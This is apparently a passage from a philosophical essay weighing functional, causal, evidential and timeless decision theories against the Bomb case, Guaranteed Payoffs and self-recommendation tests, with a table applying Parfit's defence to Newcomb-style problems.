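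According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, because if your algorithm's output were "left", the simulation would have given the same answer, there would be no bomb, and you would save $100. EDT and CDT recommend taking the right box. If you are certain that the bomb will kill you, functional decision theory violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* tries to refute this criticism, and other supporters have also answered it. They usually ask us to judge the choice as it looked before the prediction. People who take the right box always lose $100, whereas people who take the left lose nothing unless the predictor errs. Before the prediction, it is therefore better to have a rule of going left unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion. Many people would want this rule even with a much worse predictor. For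 example, someone who values her life at $10 million would want it as long as the error rate was below 1 in 100,000. Evidential and causal agents would also bind themselves to go left before the prediction.

Supporters also object that Guaranteed Payoffs makes people miss out on good bets. In their example, which is much like counterfactual mugging, a predictor pays people who win a coin toss only if it predicts they would have paid after losing. People who follow Guaranteed Payoffs keep their money when they lose, so the predictor never pays them when they win.

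These replies explain why you would want to be someone who takes the left box, but they don't make it easier to believe that you should burn to death to save $100 when you can see the bomb. *how to not do decision theory backwards* questions how much such reactions prove, arguing that a feeling that you should choose an act is only a claim that the reasons favor it, not another reason for it. MacAskill does give a reason, which is that the agent knows what both acts will lead to. But a supporter of functional decision theory can apply the same point to people who feel strongly that they should take one box.

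*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* also discusses Bomb, and its title suggests a compromise. We could treat functional decision theory as a theory of what to commit to, and use Guaranteed Payoffs to judge what is rational when you have made no commitment. Many causal theorists could accept this, but supporters of functional decision theory would have to give up the claim that taking the left box is itself rational.

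A cleverer theory can't avoid the disagreement, because Guaranteed Payoffs conflicts with self-recommendation. Suppose an agent follows any theory that satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs, and she faces the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If she sees the million, she takes the thousand as well. Like the evidential agent, she would therefore expect far more beforehand from a rule of leaving the thousand. Unless her theory is indifferent to this difference, it will recommend that she adopt that rule instead. So we have to give up either Guaranteed Payoffs or the demand that a theory recommend itself in problems like this one.

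In the 2019 debate, a critic of functional decision theory found it obvious that you shouldn't knowingly make things worse, but much less obvious that you shouldn't commit yourself to doing so later. One supporter replied that the principle sounds just as plausible when worded as "a rational person would never make things worse" or "making things worse is never good policy". Worded this way, the principle seems to rule out the commitment too, so its appeal may not support CDT alone. The reply is a fair warning against relying on how a principle sounds, but it doesn't settle which version to keep.

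### When failing counts against a theory

Pettigrew holds that failing the test counts against a theory but that passing may not count in its favor. Passing does seem to prove little, and not only because some theories endorse themselves trivially. A maximin agent who knew that she would face just the two weather choices would reject maximin, since it guarantees her 2 when another rule guarantees 3. But if she might instead face a problem in which she gets nothing whatever she does, every rule has the same worst outcome, so maximin permits her to keep using it. The rule is no better than before, and it passes only because she might face that problem.

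How much it matters that a theory fails this standard depends on why the agent wants another rule. In Parfit's example, the drug helps because the robber responds to your state of mind, and you accept the drawback of acting irrationally in order to get that response. A defender of the theory can use this argument only if the other disposition does some good besides producing the acts she calls irrational.

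| Theory and problem | Why the agent would prefer another rule beforehand | Can she use Parfit's defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted theory and the $5 ticket | She would refuse the ticket | No |
| EDT in Newcomb's Soda | She would get $1,000 for eating vanilla | No |
| CDT in Satan's Apple | She would stop after finitely many pieces | No |
| CDT in Newcomb's problem | The predictor would fill the box | Yes |
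| TDT in counterfactual mugging | The predictor would pay her if the coin landed heads | Yes |

The test therefore does more damage to EDT in the soda case than to CDT in Newcomb's problem. Before the trial, an evidential agent wants to be someone who eats vanilla, and her only reason is the $1,000 for eating it, so she can't defend eating vanilla as an irrational act worth accepting for some other benefit. She can still say that her choice is evidence about the soda when she is at the counter but was not evidence beforehand. That makes her position consistent, but it relies on the feature of EDT that the example calls into question. The causal agent in Newcomb's problem can say that she wants the predictor to fill the box and accepts the irrational act of taking only one box to get that. CDT has no such defense in Satan's Apple, although some philosophers will discount a case that requires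 infinitely many choices.

If Parfit's defence works, it also weakens the case for replacing CDT with TDT, because a causal agent's wish to be a one-boxer would be no evidence against CDT. If the defence fails, the same objection applies to TDT, because a timeless agent wishes before the coin toss that she would pay the mugger. Anyone who rejects CDT for failing to recommend itself but keeps TDT must explain why only CDT's failure counts.
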